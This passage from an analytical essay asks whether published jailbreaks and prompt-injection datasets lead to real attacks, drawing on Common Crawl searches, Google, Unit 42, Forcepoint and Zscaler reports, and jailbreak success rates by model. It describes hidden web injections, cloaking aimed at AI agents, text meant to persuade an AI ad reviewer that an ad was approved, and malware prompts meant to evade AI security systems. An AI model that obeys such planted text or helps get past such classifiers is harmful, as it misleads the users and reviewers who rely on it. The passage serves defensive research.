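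The search was also biased toward published wording. Khodayari and colleagues looked for 3,963 phrases taken from research papers, blogs and public demonstrations, or variations of those phrases. They would have missed an injection with entirely new wording, so their results can't establish what share of web injections copy published ones. A match doesn't prove copying either, because the stock command to disregard earlier instructions is too widely known to trace to a particular source.

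Many of these injections predate the LLMail-Inject contest, so they can't have come from its dataset. The Internet Archive had copies of some of the affected Common Crawl pages from about a year earlier, around October 2024, and 66% of those pages already contained an injection then. HackAPrompt and Tensor Trust are older, so the dates don't rule them out as sources.

*AI threats in the wild* (Google, 2026) describes a similar search of Common Crawl. Google searched for popular injection phrases, used Gemini to judge the purpose of each match, and had people check the results. Most early matches were harmless text in research papers, blog posts and security articles, so attackers can easily find examples without a dataset.

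Many of the real injections were pranks, attempts to promote a business or attempts to keep AI agents away. Google found few that tried to steal data and no significant number of advanced attacks, such as the data-theft prompts that security researchers had published in 2025. Researchers had already shown that serious attacks were possible. Damianakis and Psounis list several that vendors confirmed, including one that could take data from Microsoft 365 Copilot without the user clicking on anything. Publication had not yet led many people to put such attacks on the open web, but a search of the web can miss attacks on private assistants because attackers can send them by email.

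Google found 32% more malicious injections in February 2026 than in November 2025, but it gave only the percentage, so the absolute increase is unknown. Google links the rise to growing interest in these attacks, not to any particular release. AI agents were also becoming more capable and more valuable as targets.

Security companies have found more elaborate cases. *Fooling AI Agents* (2026), by Palo Alto Networks' research team Unit 42, lists 22 techniques that attackers used on live sites. One scam page selling "military glasses" hid text meant to convince an AI ad reviewer that a compliance team had already approved the advertisement. If the scammer started from a published attack, they must have adapted it to suit an ad reviewer. Unit 42 knew of no confirmed case of such an attack succeeding.

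Some attackers may also share tools. Help Net Security's *Indirect prompt injection is taking hold in the wild* reports that the security company Forcepoint found the same templates on several domains and suspected organized tooling, though neither Forcepoint nor Google found sophisticated, coordinated campaigns. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *Indirect Prompt Injection in Web Content Targets AI Agents*, another company, Zscaler, found two campaigns, one running a payment scam and the other impersonating a cryptocurrency service. Both used search spam to rank their pages higher, where AI agents were more likely to find them.

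### Copying in threat reports

The clearest case of attackers copying published jailbreaks comes from a January 2025 Google report. Computer Weekly reported that Google had seen a "handful" of cases in which attackers tried publicly known jailbreaks on Gemini, for example to get basic instructions for making malware. In one case, a government-backed hacking group pasted in publicly available prompts. The attempts failed. Google saw no original or persistent attempts to attack its models with prompts, so these hackers were relying on public jailbreaks or even simpler methods.

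In November 2025, Google reported that attackers had used FRUITSHELL, a publicly available hacking tool, in real operations. The tool gives an attacker remote control of a computer, and its code contains prompts meant to stop AI security systems from detecting it. This is direct evidence that published attacks on AI systems have reached real victims' computers. But the attackers may have chosen FRUITSHELL for its remote control, and its use doesn't show that the prompts fooled any security system.

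Attackers also use pretexts they could easily have invented themselves. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (May 2026) describes a group that asked Gemini to act as a security expert and help find flaws in routers. In other cases, Google saw attackers pose as security researchers or as students in hacking contests. A public jailbreak collection would have added little to pretexts this simple.

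The same May report shows that attackers do use public data when it helps them. Some experimented with a collection on the code-sharing site GitHub that draws on more than 85,000 software flaws reported between 2010 and 2016. Its makers had packaged it as an add-on for Claude, so that the model could use the old cases to help it find new ones. These are flaws in ordinary software, not attacks on AI models, but the attackers' interest in them shows that old public data can still be useful to an attacker.

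Other attackers can buy access to a jailbroken model instead of looking for a jailbreak, so they can use one without ever seeing it. In February 2026, Google described underground services such as Xanthorox, which claimed to run its own model but relied on jailbroken commercial ones.

None of these 2026 examples traces an incident to a published jailbreak or research dataset. That is only weak evidence that attackers don't use them, because much of this use would be invisible. Google can recognize a copied prompt only if it knows the original, and an attacker who rewords the prompt may leave nothing to match. When people run models on their own computers, AI companies can't see what they do with them. The victim of a successful injection may never notice it.

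Web searches have similar blind spots. Common Crawl leaves out most social media and anything behind a login. Khodayari and colleagues point out that a site could show an injection to AI agents and harmless text to everyone else, as web spammers did with cloaking. An attacker can also use a dataset without copying its text, as the LLMail-Inject organizers did when they generated new attacks from their taxonomy.

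Dataset publishers could make copying easier to detect by adding distinctive but unnecessary wording to some entries. If that wording turned up in a real attack, investigators would know the text had come from the dataset or from someone who had copied it. This would catch only attackers who copy carelessly, as the hackers who pasted public jailbreaks into Gemini seem to have done.

### Patched and unpatched models

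Developers of leading models do get better at blocking published attacks, but not always as soon as one argument for publishing assumes. The popular jailbreaks worked almost as well on the June 2023 version of GPT-3.5 as on the March version, and the oldest of the five most effective ones had been online for more than 240 days. More recently, Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5.6 resisted attacks from the 2025 injection contest better than their predecessors. In these cases the improvement came with a new model, so users of the old one had to switch to benefit.

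Developers can also update their defenses between model releases. Google says it used what it learned from one attacker's misuse of Gemini to strengthen both the model and its classifiers. But if a fix mainly detects familiar wording, attackers can still start from a published attack and reword it.

The opposing argument is that older and open-weight models remain exposed. How much this matters depends on who chooses the model. Someone who wants forbidden information can choose whichever model is easiest to jailbreak, so if the leading model is patched, they may just switch to another. But they may not need a published jailbreak for the easiest models. Dolly, an open-weight model that Shen and colleagues tested in 2023, answered 86% of the forbidden questions when asked directly and 87% with a jailbreak. For Vicuna, another open-weight model, jailbreaks raised the rate more, from 48% to 66%.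 A published jailbreak probably helps most with a model that is capable enough to be useful and refuses by default, but whose developer hasn't yet blocked that jailbreak.

The victim of an indirect injection chooses the model, so the attacker has to hope it is a weak one. In Khodayari and colleagues' tests, small open-weight models followed 4.2% of the injections and large ones followed 1.2%, while medium-sized open-weight models and closed models each followed 0.6%. Open weights alone therefore didn't make a model more vulnerable. The page's format also mattered, as small models followed 8% of injections when they received the page as plain text, which removes the clues that a passage was hidden.

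An injection can stay on a web page for years at almost no cost, so it can still work on an outdated assistant even if it fails against every updated one. Publishing only attacks that fail on leading models doesn't remove this risk. For example, the 95 attacks released from the 2025 contest still expose people who use Qwen or similar models.
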